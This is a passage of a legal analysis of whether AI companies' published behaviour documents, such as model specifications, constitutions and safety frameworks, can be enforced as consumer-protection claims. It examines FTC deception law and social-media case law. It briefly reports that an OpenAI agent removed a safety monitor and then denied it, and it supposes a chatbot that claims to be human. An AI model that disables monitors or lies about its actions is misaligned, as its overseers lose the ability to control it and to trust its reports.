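# Whether Published AI Behavior Commitments Are Enforceable Under Consumer Protection Law

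## What AI companies publish about their models' behavior, and what deception law asks

Companies that build large AI models publish documents about how those models will behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They also publish safety frameworks, system cards, usage policies and pledges to governments. A behavior commitment is any published statement by a company about how its model will act, or how the company will train, test or restrain it.

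Consumer protection law prohibits businesses from misleading people about their products, including new kinds of products that have no special rule. The main US provision is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, enforced by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. So if a model does something that its maker's published rules forbid, the maker may have deceived its customers. No court appears to have decided whether this is deception by early December 2026, though state and private plaintiffs raised parts of the question in lawsuits that year.

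### Model specifications and constitutions

A model specification sets out the rules and values that a company trains its model to follow. OpenAI released its first in 2024. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and reviewers from research, product, legal, policy and other teams approve the result. OpenAI says the primary audience is human and lists users among the intended readers, along with employees, developers, researchers and policymakers. Naming users as readers would make it harder for a company to argue that its specification is an internal engineering document.

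The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from October 29, 2026. The announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, presents the Spec as a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, now organized around five values: staying faithful to what people intend, keeping harm low, being honest and open, strengthening people's ability to decide for themselves, and acting with care. The October update was at least the fifth in fourteen months. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record earlier ones on September 12, October 27 and December 18, 2025, and on August 18, 2026.

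Anyone who alleges that a model broke the Spec therefore has to find the version that applied at the time. Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026) notes that a week before the October update, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence) had removed a safety monitor and then denied it. According to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the new Spec has a section on human oversight under which the model should not get around monitoring, correction or shutdown. OpenAI published that section after the incident, but the earlier Spec already contained norms on honesty that could apply to the denial.

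The October 27, 2025 version of the Spec gives each instruction one of five levels of authority (OpenAI, 2025). Nobody can override a root-level rule in a conversation, and only OpenAI can vary a system-level one. Developer-level and user-level defaults rank below these, and the people at those levels can switch them off by explicit instruction. Guidelines rank lowest, and context alone can override them. For example, if a user asks the model to talk like a pirate, the guideline against swearing stops applying even if nobody mentions swearing, so a model that swears at that user has not violated the Spec.

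Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an older one and found this hierarchy basically unchanged, except that the instruction to control and communicate side effects (the unintended consequences of an agent's actions) moved from root level to user level, so a user can now set it aside. Mowshowitz regretted the move but relayed an assessment from Opus, one of Anthropic's Claude models, that it makes no functional difference. But a complaint would now have to establish that the user had not waived the rule.

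The Spec's firmest language is in its short list of "red-line principles", which Mowshowitz also found unchanged. One reads: "Our models should never be used to facilitate critical and high severity harms". The examples that follow include nuclear and biological weapons, terrorism and child abuse. OpenAI has a standing caveat that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as quoted in KIberblick's report on the current version.

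OpenAI gives several reasons for the hedge. Training can lag behind changes to the Spec, can teach the wrong behavior by accident, and can never cover every situation, and a model may generalize from it in unintended ways. OpenAI also aims to write the Spec "somewhere around 0-3 months ahead of the present", so some sentences are inaccurate by design on the day they are published. It tells readers that the Spec is "not a claim that our models already behave this way perfectly today". It also measures the gap between the Spec and its models' behavior with a public test suite, which *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presented. A defense lawyer would present all of this to a judge early in a case.

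Anthropic's constitution serves a similar purpose in a different style. The January 21, 2026 edition of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith as lead authors and several Claude models as contributors. On its web page for the document, Anthropic explains that it writes primarily for Claude and prefers precision to accessibility. It also calls the constitution the "final authority" on its vision for Claude. The constitution covers only mainline, general-access Claude models, and Anthropic warns that some specialized models do not fully fit it, so a departure by one of those models would be weak evidence of deception.

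*Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reported that the January edition moved away from rigid rules toward reasoning from principles. It therefore contains fewer sentences that a particular output could prove false. Some hard constraints remain, including a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic warns, much as OpenAI does, that "Claude’s behavior might not always reflect the constitution’s ideals". But in the next sentence Anthropic makes a firm commitment about its own conduct, promising to be open, for example in its system cards, "about the ways in which Claude’s behavior comes apart from our intentions".

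### Frameworks, system cards, usage policies and pledges

A safety framework is a public document in which a company names the dangerous capabilities it tests for and the safeguards it will then apply. OpenAI says its Preparedness Framework covers the "safeguards required as those risks rise". Anthropic has had a Responsible Scaling Policy since September 2023. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, 2026, and was the third version in ten weeks. Anthropic keeps the old versions online with marked-up comparisons, which it says is to inform the public. It also publishes a separate policy on reporting noncompliance and protecting those who report it from retaliation. These documents would give an investigator an excellent record of Anthropic's commitments. However, Anthropic hedges those commitments in the policy's subtitle by calling it "a voluntary framework".

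A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing its tests, failures and safeguards. Each card is tied to a model, and one card may cover several products. When OpenAI brought o3-pro to ChatGPT in June 2025, the release notes referred readers to the existing o3 card for full safety details because both products ran on the same underlying model. Cards mostly contain findings, while the other documents contain rules. According to Goa (2026), in *Anthropic Bans Cruelty to Claude, Still Won’t Say What It Protects*, the card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that the model puts the probability of its own consciousness at 15 to 20 percent. The statement that the model gave this estimate in testing is either accurate or not, regardless of whether the estimate is right. Disclosing a failure in a card can help a company by making it harder to argue that the company hid it, but omitting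 a known failure can hurt the company.

Usage policies tell customers what they may do with a model, so most of their sentences impose duties on the customer. Anthropic's latest update, which took effect on November 12, 2026, adds a rule against "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" toward Claude, which Anthropic means "to apply only in extreme cases". A customer who breaks such a rule has not been deceived. Some commitments about the model do appear alongside these rules, though. Claude can end a conversation with an abusive user, but Goa reports a strict exception for users who seem at risk of harming themselves or others, and a frightened person might well rely on that exception.

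Companies have also made pledges to governments. On July 21, 2023, officials from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI affirmed eight principles at the White House. In a commentary written soon afterwards, *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren’t Just Voluntary*, the law firm Kelley Drye identified definite commitments to test systems internally and externally for listed risks and to report capabilities and limitations publicly. It also noted softer verbs, such as "developing" and "prioritizing". A pledge to the government may not count as a promise to consumers, but several companies repeated the commitments on their own websites, where their customers could read them.

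Kelley Drye's main point was that a company that voluntarily joins a program is still not free to misstate whether it follows the program. The FTC has brought numerous cases against businesses that falsely claimed to comply with voluntary schemes for transferring data from Europe. The argument seems right, so a framework is not unenforceable merely because it is voluntary. But a given sentence in the framework may still be too vague to be false.

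### The three-part test

Congress did not define "deceptive" in Section 5. The working definition comes from the FTC's 1983 *Policy Statement on Deception*, which describes the agency's own approach and is not a statute, but courts have accepted it. The FTC appended the statement to its 1984 decision in *Cliffdale Associates*, and a federal appeals court cited it with approval in *Kraft v. FTC* in 1992, according to an outline of FTC law from the New York Intellectual Property Law Association (NYIPLA). The FTC (2016) restated the same test in the same terms.

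The test has three parts, and a claim fails if any of them is missing.

- **There must be a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead.** A representation is a factual claim that a business makes to consumers, expressly or by implication. An omission is something the business left out that consumers needed in order not to be misled. "Likely" means that the FTC does not have to produce a person who was actually fooled.
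- **The FTC judges the matter from the position of a consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances.** If the business aims its claim mainly at a particular group, the standard becomes a reasonable member of that group. OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to the Model Spec in December 2025. If it promoted those principles mainly to parents, the relevant reader would be a reasonable parent.
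- **The representation must be material, meaning likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct about the product.** In the FTC's account, materiality can often be presumed from the nature of the practice, and in other cases the agency may need evidence.

The 1983 statement also includes the phrase "to the consumer's detriment", which the American Bar Association's chapter *Deceptive and Unfair Practices* reproduces. In practice, detriment is part of materiality rather than a fourth requirement. The FTC reasons that injury is likely if people would probably have chosen differently without the false claim. The agency therefore does not have to prove actual injury, according to the NYIPLA outline.

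None of the three parts concerns the company's state of mind, so the FTC does not have to show that anyone intended to mislead. This matters a great deal for AI models. A company can train a model in good faith to follow a rule, believe the training worked, and publish the rule; if the model then behaves otherwise, sincerity is no answer to a charge of deception. (It may well affect whether a regulator bothers to bring one.)

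The FTC also judges a statement by the overall impression it leaves rather than clause by clause. Kelley Drye says the relevant reader is an ordinary consumer and "not … a contracts lawyer", and concludes that vague wording may not save a company. This test could help or hurt OpenAI. The October 2025 Model Spec puts its hedge in the overview, before any of the rules, so people who read from the top see it first, but those who encounter a red-line principle in a news story or an advertisement may never see it.

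### Unfairness, contract and the laws outside Section 5

Section 5 bans both unfair and deceptive practices, which are separate charges. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. An unfairness charge does not require a published statement, so a chatbot that pushed vulnerable users toward self-harm might support the charge even if its maker had published nothing about its behavior. A deception charge requires a misleading statement, omission or practice, but not proof of injury. Companies' published documents therefore matter much more to deception claims than to unfairness claims.

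A customer who sues for breach of contract has to show that the promise was part of an agreement with the company and, ordinarily, that breaking it caused a loss. A constitution or safety framework that the terms of service never mention may not be part of that agreement. Deception law does not require the promise to be part of a contract. Kelley Drye lists privacy policies, terms of service, blog posts and public forums among the places where a company can make a promise that the FTC will hold it to. The FTC also does not need to be a party to a customer's contract to bring a case.

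Every U.S. state has a consumer protection law against deceptive or unfair practices. The state attorney general enforces it, and private plaintiffs can often sue under it. The European Union's general law against misleading consumers is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive (2005/29/EC), or UCPD, which has its own tests for whether a practice is misleading.

### Process promises and outcome promises

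Behavior commitments come in two kinds, and the kind affects almost every part of proving one untrue. A process promise describes what the company does, such as training, testing or monitoring a model in a stated way. An outcome promise describes what the model will or will not do.

OpenAI's documents contain several process promises among the rules for the model. The company commits never to use system messages (hidden instructions it adds to a conversation) to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It says it intends to optimize responses for the user's benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit the user. It also says the public Spec, though incomplete, is "fully consistent with our intended model behavior", which would be false if staff were training models toward a contrary internal policy. When it announced the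 October update, OpenAI described its own role as writing the Spec, setting boundaries and training models to respect them, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Anthropic's commitment to be open about Claude's departures and the 2023 pledge to test for listed risks are also process promises.

The evidence needed to settle such claims is inside the company, in training plans, system messages, test logs, and employees' memories. If it shows that OpenAI deliberately inserted a slanted system message, the company could not defend its statement with statistics about how models behave. The caveat about production models does not help either, since it does not cover OpenAI's own conduct, which was the subject of the promise.

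The ban on helping with biological weapons is an outcome promise if a reader takes it as a description of what Claude will do. So is the exception for users at risk, which concerns when Claude will end a chat. The evidence of whether such a promise was kept is the model's behavior, which can vary from one run to the next. The companies' hedges fully apply to these promises.

Some sentences are harder to classify. OpenAI writes in its red-line principles that it "will not allow" its models to be used for manipulation at scale. This is a statement about OpenAI's own conduct, but OpenAI carries it out partly through the model's refusals and partly through monitoring and account bans, so a plaintiff might have to prove failures in both. Many more sentences are written as instructions. Mowshowitz quotes a root-level rule that GPT "should treat the side effects of its actions as real", even when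 the task looks like a simulation. An instruction is neither true nor false, so it becomes an outcome promise only if a reasonable consumer would take it to mean that GPT does act this way.

The question is therefore which individual sentences in these texts, if untrue in practice, would be likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their choice or conduct.

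## When a published rule counts as a claim made to consumers

A plaintiff who claims that a sentence in a model specification misled consumers must first show that the sentence is a representation. The most useful decisions involve social media companies, which also publish long rules about what their products allow. These companies have usually argued that their statements were not addressed to consumers, were too vague to be true or false, or only expressed an aspiration. Each argument has succeeded in some cases and failed in others.

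### Documents written for someone else

Probably few ChatGPT users have opened the Model Spec, and Anthropic says it wrote its constitution primarily for Claude, so a company could argue that neither document makes any claim to consumers. The best authority against that argument is the California Supreme Court's 2002 decision in *Kasky v. Nike*. Critics had accused Nike of tolerating abusive conditions in the Asian factories that made its shoes. Nike responded in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a California resident, sued under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, alleging that these responses contained false statements about pay and working conditions. Nike argued that the First Amendment fully protected its statements because they were part of a public debate.

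The court ruled for Kasky, four to three. It classed Nike's statements as commercial speech, which gets less protection, based on the speaker, the intended audience, and the content of the message. Nike was a business trying to reach shoe buyers, either directly or through people who influence them, such as reporters, and it made factual statements about its own operations to promote sales. The majority also noted that Nike was in a good position to check facts about its own business before publishing them. The court never decided whether the statements were false. The US Supreme Court agreed to hear the case but dismissed it in 2003 without ruling on whether the speech was commercial, and the parties settled.

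If other courts follow *Kasky*, a company gains little by writing for researchers and journalists, because it can expect them to influence customers. OpenAI is in a weaker position because it lists users among the Model Spec's readers. Developers are customers too, although some state statutes protect only people who buy mainly for personal or household purposes. The majority's point about checking facts applies much better to promises about process than to promises about outcomes, because OpenAI can read its own system messages before it publishes a claim about them, but it cannot learn everything a model will do through testing.

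*Kasky* settles only how much constitutional protection a statement gets. The plaintiff still needs a statute that covers the statement. In *Prager University v. Google* (2020), a conservative video producer sued after YouTube restricted access to some of its videos, partly under the Lanham Act, the federal law that lets businesses sue over false advertising. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that YouTube's statements about its moderation rules were not advertising or promotion, because YouTube wrote them to explain a tool to its users. A competitor who sued OpenAI under the Lanham Act over the Model Spec would meet the same objection, but the FTC would not, since Section 5 covers deceptive practices in commerce generally and not only advertisements.

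Statements to public officials are harder to turn into consumer claims. Muslim Advocates, a civil rights group, sued Facebook's leaders in the District of Columbia in April 2021, alleging that they had falsely told Congress and civil rights leaders that the company removes content once it learns that the content breaks its rules. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General filed a brief in support. According to MediaPost's *D.C.'s AG Sides Against Facebook In Battle Over 'Hate Speech'*, Facebook denied misrepresenting anything and argued that its statements were qualified by the need to know about the content and then judge whether it broke the rules. Public accounts do not make clear how the suit ended, so it is better evidence of the two sides' arguments than of the law.

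In *Bogard v. TikTok Inc*, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California briefly rejected a similar theory. The plaintiffs had reported dangerous videos to TikTok and YouTube, mostly without getting them removed. They sued over statements including TikTok's testimony to the Senate that it had found no evidence of a "black out challenge" on its platform. The judge wrote that there were perhaps many reasons why Senate testimony could not support a misrepresentation claim under state common law, and that these plaintiffs had in any case not stated one on their own behalf. The 2023 White House pledges are open to the same objection, except where companies repeated them on their own websites.

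### The First Amendment objection

AI companies can argue, as Nike could not, that their product is itself speech. Several groups made this argument in comments on the FTC's July 2026 proposed policy statement on accuracy in AI systems. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) argues that a company exercises editorial judgment when it selects training material and sets policies for a model's outputs. It relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as protected expression, and on lower-court rulings that protect search results. It also cites *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), a case about a man who had falsely claimed to hold the Medal of Honor, in which the Court refused to recognize a general First Amendment exception for false statements.

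*Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) makes much the same case and adds a comparison with newspapers. The three groups argue that nobody would regard it as ordinary consumer protection if an agency announced that newspapers had implicitly promised their readers the truth, and that any paper with an undisclosed ideological aim must change its editorial practices or carry a prominent disclaimer. They argue that the same is true of AI models.

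None of these groups objects to ordinary deception cases, though. ICLE accepts that the FTC may pursue false or misleading factual claims in marketing, and that published AI policies could in principle mislead reasonable consumers. The three advocacy groups distinguish what a company tells customers about a product from what an expressive product itself contains, and they accept that Section 5 applies to the former. This matches the usual reply to the First Amendment objection. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Central Hudson* (1980), the Constitution protects commercial speech only if it is not misleading. A company may therefore train a model to be as partisan or blunt as it likes, but it may not tell customers that it trained it differently.

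The constitutional problem is small when a court can check a published statement against a fact about the company's conduct. It grows when the only proof of falsity is the content of the model's answers. If a company promises that its model treats political questions fairly, a court could find the promise false only by deciding what fair treatment is, and the objectors do not want officials to have that power. *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement* (2026), by a former FTC official, suggests a workable boundary. The FTC would review only what it can verify, such as whether a system followed a stated constraint, consulted the sources it was supposed to consult, or avoided specified data. It would leave the quality and viewpoint of a model's advice alone. Most process promises and some outcome promises are verifiable in this sense.

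### Specific promises and Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Social media companies raise it as a defense against most complaints about what they failed to take down. In the Ninth Circuit, however, the defense fails if the company's duty comes from something other than its role as a publisher, and a promise can create such a duty.

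The rule goes back to *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009). A woman's former boyfriend had put nude pictures of her on a fake Yahoo profile. Yahoo's director of communications promised her by phone to see personally to the profile's removal, but Yahoo then did nothing. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim that Yahoo had been negligent in not removing the profile, because removing content is part of a publisher's role, but allowed the claim that Yahoo had broken its promise to remove it.

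The court extended this to a company's general announcements in a case about Yolo, an add-on to Snapchat that let teenagers receive anonymous messages. Yolo told new users that it would ban them for inappropriate usage and reveal the identity of anyone who sent harassing messages. The plaintiffs alleged that it never did so, and pointed out that it had no more than ten staff for ten million active users. One girl who had received death threats asked Yolo to identify the senders and got no reply. Another user, Carson Bride, tried and failed to find out who was sending him humiliating messages, and later died by suicide.

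The trial court dismissed the whole case under Section 230, but the Ninth Circuit revived the misrepresentation claims. In *The Estate of Carson Bride v. Yolo Technologies, Inc*, Siler (2024) explained that a court first asks where the duty comes from, and here it came from Yolo's own promise. The court then asks what the duty requires, and Section 230 applies at this step only if monitoring other people's content is the sole way to comply. Siler wrote that the statute "does not immunize them from breaking their promises". But he added that the decision did not make every violation of a company's terms of service actionable, and he left Yolo free to argue that its statements were warnings to bullies and not promises to their victims.

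Six months later, in *Doe v. Grindr Inc.*, the same court rejected a claim that looked similar. A 15-year-old boy had told the dating app that he was over 18. The app matched him with four adult men, and he alleged that each of them raped him. His misrepresentation claim rested on Grindr's statement that it designed the app "to create a safe and secure environment for its users". The judges held that this statement described Grindr's moderation policy, so Section 230 protected it. They added that the statement was too general to enforce, compared with the promises in *Barnes* and *Yolo*.

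Section 230 would probably help an AI company less than it helped Grindr. The statute covers information that somebody else provided, and a service has no immunity for content it helped create or develop. A chatbot's answer comes from the company's own model, although the company might still invoke the statute where the model just repeats a web page. The second ground in Grindr's case also applies to AI companies, because it does not depend on who wrote the content. A promise that a model is "safe" or "responsible" is hardly more specific than what Grindr told its customers.

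### What happened to Yolo's promises

Later events have greatly weakened the simple contrast that commentators often draw between these two cases, in which Yolo made specific statements and lost while Grindr made vague ones and won. The Ninth Circuit had decided only that Section 230 did not block the claims against Yolo. The case then went back to the trial judge, Fred Slaughter, who still had to decide whether Yolo's statements were actionable misrepresentations.

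By then Yolo had stopped paying its lawyers and no longer defended itself, which usually means the plaintiffs win. But *The YOLO Remand Shows Why the 9th Circuit Should Stop Carving Up* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Slaughter refused them a judgment in March 2026 and again in May, when he also dismissed the case. Bloomberg Law's *Anonymous Messaging App Escapes Deceptive Ad Suit Over Bullying* (2026) adds that he did not let the plaintiffs try a third time. They could still appeal.

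Slaughter had two main objections to treating the statements as promises. First, he thought their conditions were too subjective. "This moisturizer is oil-free" is true or false for every buyer, but whether Yolo would act depended on conditions nobody could define exactly, such as what counted as "inappropriate usage" or how bad a message had to be before it was harassing. Second, he found that Yolo was addressing bullies, telling them as "you" what would happen if they misbehaved, and he did not see this as a promise victims could rely on.

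Both objections could seriously weaken legal claims based on AI documents. Model rules contain many conditions with unclear limits, such as OpenAI's red line against "critical and high severity harms". A rule about biological weapons is narrower and would better withstand the objection that it is vague. A defense lawyer could also argue that Anthropic addressed its constitution to Claude rather than to consumers, just as Yolo addressed its warnings to bullies.

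Several things limit the ruling's weight. It comes from a single trial judge in a case that only one side argued. The reading also seems strained, since a teenager who learns that an app will unmask harassers will feel safer using it, and Yolo presumably knew that. Some of the things that Slaughter found missing, such as proof that Yolo knew its statements were false and meant victims to rely on them, are requirements for a private fraud claim. The FTC does not have to prove them, though it would still have to deal with the vagueness.

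Slaughter's view of the First Amendment's role in this case seems to have shifted. In February 2025 he held that Yolo's ability and intent to honor its representations were separate from any First Amendment interest in controlling its platform. Goldman, in *First Amendment Doesn’t Apply to Descriptions of Content Moderation Practices*, objected that commercial speech keeps some protection. He also cited a later ruling, *NetChoice v. Bonta*, under which laws that require services to enforce their stated policies must survive strict scrutiny, the most demanding constitutional test. In March 2026 Slaughter wrote that a court could raise First Amendment problems if it second-guessed Yolo's decision that a message it had reviewed did not break the rules. An AI company would have a similar argument if it were sued over a borderline answer, but not if it had done none of the testing it advertised.

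Goldman has criticized the Ninth Circuit's approach from the start. In *When It Comes to Section 230, the Ninth Circuit is a Chaos*, he complained that plaintiffs could now get around Section 230 by suing over almost any disclosure on a website, even if they lost later. He was right about how the Yolo case would go, but that doesn't show the appeals court was wrong to separate the two questions. A company that had made a firmer promise than Yolo's would have had no good reason to escape the suit at the first stage.

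### Rules, factual claims and puffery

*Bogard* is the most helpful decision for reading a long document sentence by sentence. The plaintiffs challenged seven statements, and the judge sorted them by type.

Several of the statements were bans on content, such as YouTube's ban on choking games and TikTok's ban on dangerous challenges. The judge held that a company that bans a kind of content has not claimed that its platform is free of it. Other statements described how the company handled reports of content. YouTube had written that it reviews reported content and that content violating its guidelines "is removed", and TikTok had said in a video that "every report that is sent to TikTok is checked". The judge considered these a closer call and concluded that the plaintiffs had plausibly alleged false statements of fact. The companies argued that removal depended on their subjective judgment,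 but that did not persuade the judge at such an early stage. The claims still failed because no plaintiff had alleged seeing and relying on any of these particular statements.

This distinction applies fairly well to AI documents. "The assistant should not help with X" resembles a content ban, so by itself it does not amount to a claim that the assistant never helps with X. "We test every model for X before release" resembles TikTok's statement about checking reports. However, the judge's sorting was imperfect, because it classed as mere policy description YouTube's statement that it uses "a combination of human reviewers and machine learning" and applies its rules to everyone equally. Whether a company employs human reviewers is a matter of fact, and a better-pleaded complaint ought to be able to challenge that statement.

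Private plaintiffs will often fail to prove reliance, as these did, because so few people read the documents. A published rule can still count as a claim to consumers even when those plaintiffs cannot sue over it. The FTC does not have to find a customer who read the safety framework, but it does have to show that the statement was material.

Some statements fail earlier because they are puffery, meaning praise or aspiration too vague for a reasonable person to rely on. In *Prager*, YouTube had said that everyone deserves to have a voice and that people should be able to speak freely. The Ninth Circuit called these statements opinion or puffery because no evidence could prove them false. Sayyed also classifies as puffery two slogans that the FTC quoted from AI companies' marketing, "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket". He argues that if the FTC thinks consumers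 take something more definite from a slogan, it should produce surveys or other evidence of how they understand it. The agency has usually relied on such evidence when an implied claim is not reasonably clear from the words themselves.

*Murphy v. Twitter*, which a California appeals court decided in 2021, shows how a company's other terms can undercut a general commitment. Twitter had banned Meghan Murphy, a Canadian writer, over posts about transgender people. She argued that it had told users it would not censor their views and would give notice before changing its rules. The court held that Section 230 barred her claims and that they would have failed in any case. Nobody at Twitter had made her a specific personal promise like the one Barnes received, and the terms of service reserved the right to close an account for any reason or none. In federal court, *Yolo* has since weakened the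 distinction between personal promises and general statements, because Yolo's statements went to all of its users, but terms that reserve such a right still matter.

### Codes of conduct and corporate goals

A constitution for an AI model resembles a company's code of ethics, and courts have been reluctant to treat codes of ethics as factual claims. In 2010 Mark Hurd, the chief executive of Hewlett-Packard, resigned after the company concluded that he had broken its Standards of Business Conduct, and the share price fell. A union retirement fund sued under securities law, arguing that HP had misled investors about how its executives behaved by publishing and promoting the standards. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim in *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017). It held that such a code is "inherently aspirational" because it expresses a view about how people ought to act and does not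 imply that they always do. The judges also worried that ruling otherwise would turn any misconduct into securities fraud, especially since public companies in practice have to adopt a code.

The D.C. Court of Appeals, by contrast, held in *Earth Island Institute v. Coca-Cola* (2024) that aspirational statements can mislead if together they give consumers a false impression of what a company is doing now. Coca-Cola had published environmental goals, such as making all of its packaging recyclable by 2025, along with more general statements about acting sustainably. Earth Island, an environmental nonprofit, alleged that Coca-Cola was one of the world's largest plastic polluters and was not making the serious effort its statements suggested. The trial court dismissed the case because the statements were goals. The appeals court reversed and let the suit go ahead, but did not decide whether Coca-Cola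 had deceived anyone.

The two decisions conflict less than they seem to, because one applied securities law to a code for employees and the other applied a broad consumer statute to statements about a company's products and operations. The D.C. statute is also relatively favorable to plaintiffs. The same court held in another case that a plaintiff can prove an unintentional misrepresentation under the statute by the ordinary civil standard of more likely than not, as Bloomberg Law's *DC Gets Facebook User Data Deception Lawsuit Revived on Appeal* (2025) reported.

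An AI company would naturally cite *Hewlett-Packard*, and it would be right about some passages, since much of Anthropic's constitution describes the character that Anthropic hopes Claude will have. But Claude's behavior is the product Anthropic sells, and Anthropic uses the constitution to train Claude, whereas HP's investors were not buying Hurd's compliance with the code, and HP had not created him. A customer therefore has a much better reason to read "Claude should do this" as information about Claude than an investor has to read "employees should do this" as information about the chief executive.

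The argument about compulsory codes is also weaker for AI. Nobody requires Anthropic to publish a constitution. A 2025 California law does require the largest developers to publish a safety framework, but it also requires them to follow that framework, so a customer would have more reason to expect compliance.

### What a hedge does

Companies often write "we aim to" or "we strive to" instead of "we will". The sentence still makes a factual claim, but the wording changes what a plaintiff has to disprove. A single bad answer tends to disprove "Claude refuses these requests", which describes Claude's behavior. The same answer is very weak evidence against "We aim for Claude to refuse these requests", which describes Anthropic's purposes and, by implication, its efforts. To disprove that claim, a plaintiff would need evidence that Anthropic had no such aim or did nothing to pursue it.

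Proving that a company never intended to follow its published rule is difficult but not impossible. As the *Bogard* judge noted, a promise about the future can be a misrepresentation in California if the speaker never intended to perform it. In the Yolo case, Siler inferred from the size of the staff that Yolo had perhaps never meant to keep its promise. Similar evidence at an AI company would be a safety team with no computing budget, or a rule that appears nowhere in the training data or the tests. A regulator can demand such records at the start of an investigation, whereas a private plaintiff usually gets them only after surviving a motion to dismiss.

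The company's knowledge also matters. The *Bogard* judge cited another judge's ruling, from the social media addiction litigation, that even a normally harmless statement can become actionable if the company knows facts that make it deceitful. So "we aim to make our models honest" is safe while training goes roughly as planned, but much less safe if internal tests have shown for months that the next model lies more than the last one and the company has decided to do nothing about it.

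Hedges in a separate document are less reliable. ICLE gathered disclaimers from the terms of service of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and others. All of them warn users that outputs may be wrong, and ICLE argues that these specific warnings outweigh any loose suggestion of accuracy. This is convincing for accuracy, but a warning that Claude may make mistakes does not cover the possibility that Anthropic might skip a test it promised to run, or train Claude toward a goal it has not disclosed. Sayyed, who otherwise criticizes the FTC's proposal, agrees with the agency that a disclaimer buried in terms of service cannot cure a prominent contrary impression. In *Bogard*, the platforms had also published a more careful version of their promise, saying they would remove content if they found it in violation. The judge would not say at that stage that the careful version overrode the plain one.

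The FTC focuses on the overall impression a claim gives, which also counts against a company that relies on such hedges. But Kelley Drye concedes that most of the agency's privacy cases settled, so courts have tested this approach less often than the number of cases might suggest.

### Six sentences from current documents

OpenAI commits never to use system messages to intentionally compromise the model's objectivity in products such as ChatGPT. This commitment is likely actionable because it is an absolute statement by a seller about its own conduct in a named consumer product, and an investigator could check it by reading the system messages. "Objectivity" is contested, and challenging a subtle slant might raise First Amendment problems, but an instruction to favor an advertiser would not be a hard case.

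OpenAI's statement that the public Spec is "fully consistent with our intended model behavior" also counts as a claim made to consumers, because it describes a present fact and is not qualified by "aim to". OpenAI would probably focus its defense on materiality, arguing that customers do not choose a chatbot on this basis.

OpenAI's statement that it "will not allow" its models to be used for manipulation at scale is arguably a claim made to consumers. The verb is closer to YouTube's "is removed" than to a list of banned content, which helps a plaintiff. But "manipulation" and "at scale" are the kind of threshold that defeated the case against Yolo, and a reasonable reader may understand the sentence as a promise to enforce a policy, not a guarantee that nobody will ever get past it. A plaintiff would have a strong claim with evidence that OpenAI had found a large manipulation campaign and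 knowingly left it running, but not with evidence that one had slipped through.

Anthropic promises in its constitution to be open "about the ways in which Claude’s behavior comes apart from our intentions". This is a promise about Anthropic's own process, so the caveat about Claude's imperfect behavior does not cover it. It is harder to treat as a claim to consumers because Anthropic does not say how much it will disclose or how soon, and because it wrote the document mainly for Claude. Concealing a serious failure that Anthropic had already confirmed would probably overcome the vagueness, but omitting a minor one would not.

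Anthropic has marketed Claude as "trained . . . to be safe, accurate, and secure", which is probably puffery. The FTC quoted this line, and Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF repeat it. Because the line is marketing, its audience is not an issue. But it has almost the same structure as Grindr's statement that it designed its app to be safe and secure, which the Ninth Circuit found too general to enforce. Only proof that Anthropic had done no meaningful training of this kind would be likely to change the result.

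xAI describes its Grok model as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers". ICLE and Sayyed both treat this as puffery, and for "truth-seeking" they are surely right. "Unfiltered" is less clear. A filter is a real component that a company either runs or doesn't, so if xAI were secretly blocking answers on some ordinary topic, a consumer who had chosen Grok for that one word would have a plausible complaint.

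## What counts as breaking the rule when a model's behavior varies

A plaintiff who has established that a published rule is a claim to consumers must then show that the claim was untrue. For most products, this can be checked directly. But a language model can answer a question correctly ninety-nine times and wrongly the hundredth, even if its maker trained it carefully to get the answer right. The FTC defines a misrepresentation as an express or implied statement "contrary to fact", so whether a published rule is a misrepresentation depends largely on which fact it asserts.

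Suppose a company sells a chatbot, licenses the underlying model to other businesses, and publishes this rule: "Our model will not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks." On the same page, the company says it trains the model to follow the rule and tests it before each release. A customer then learns that the chatbot told someone it was human. Whether the company deceived its customers depends on why this happened, how often it happens, and what the company knew.

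### Four theories of breach

A plaintiff could argue that the company never did what it said, that the model fails more often than the wording implies, that the company knew of failures and kept silent, or that it made exceptions without disclosing them.

A broken process promise is the simplest of these to prove. If the company never trained the model on the rule, or released a version without testing it, its description of its own conduct was false even if the chatbot answered honestly every time.

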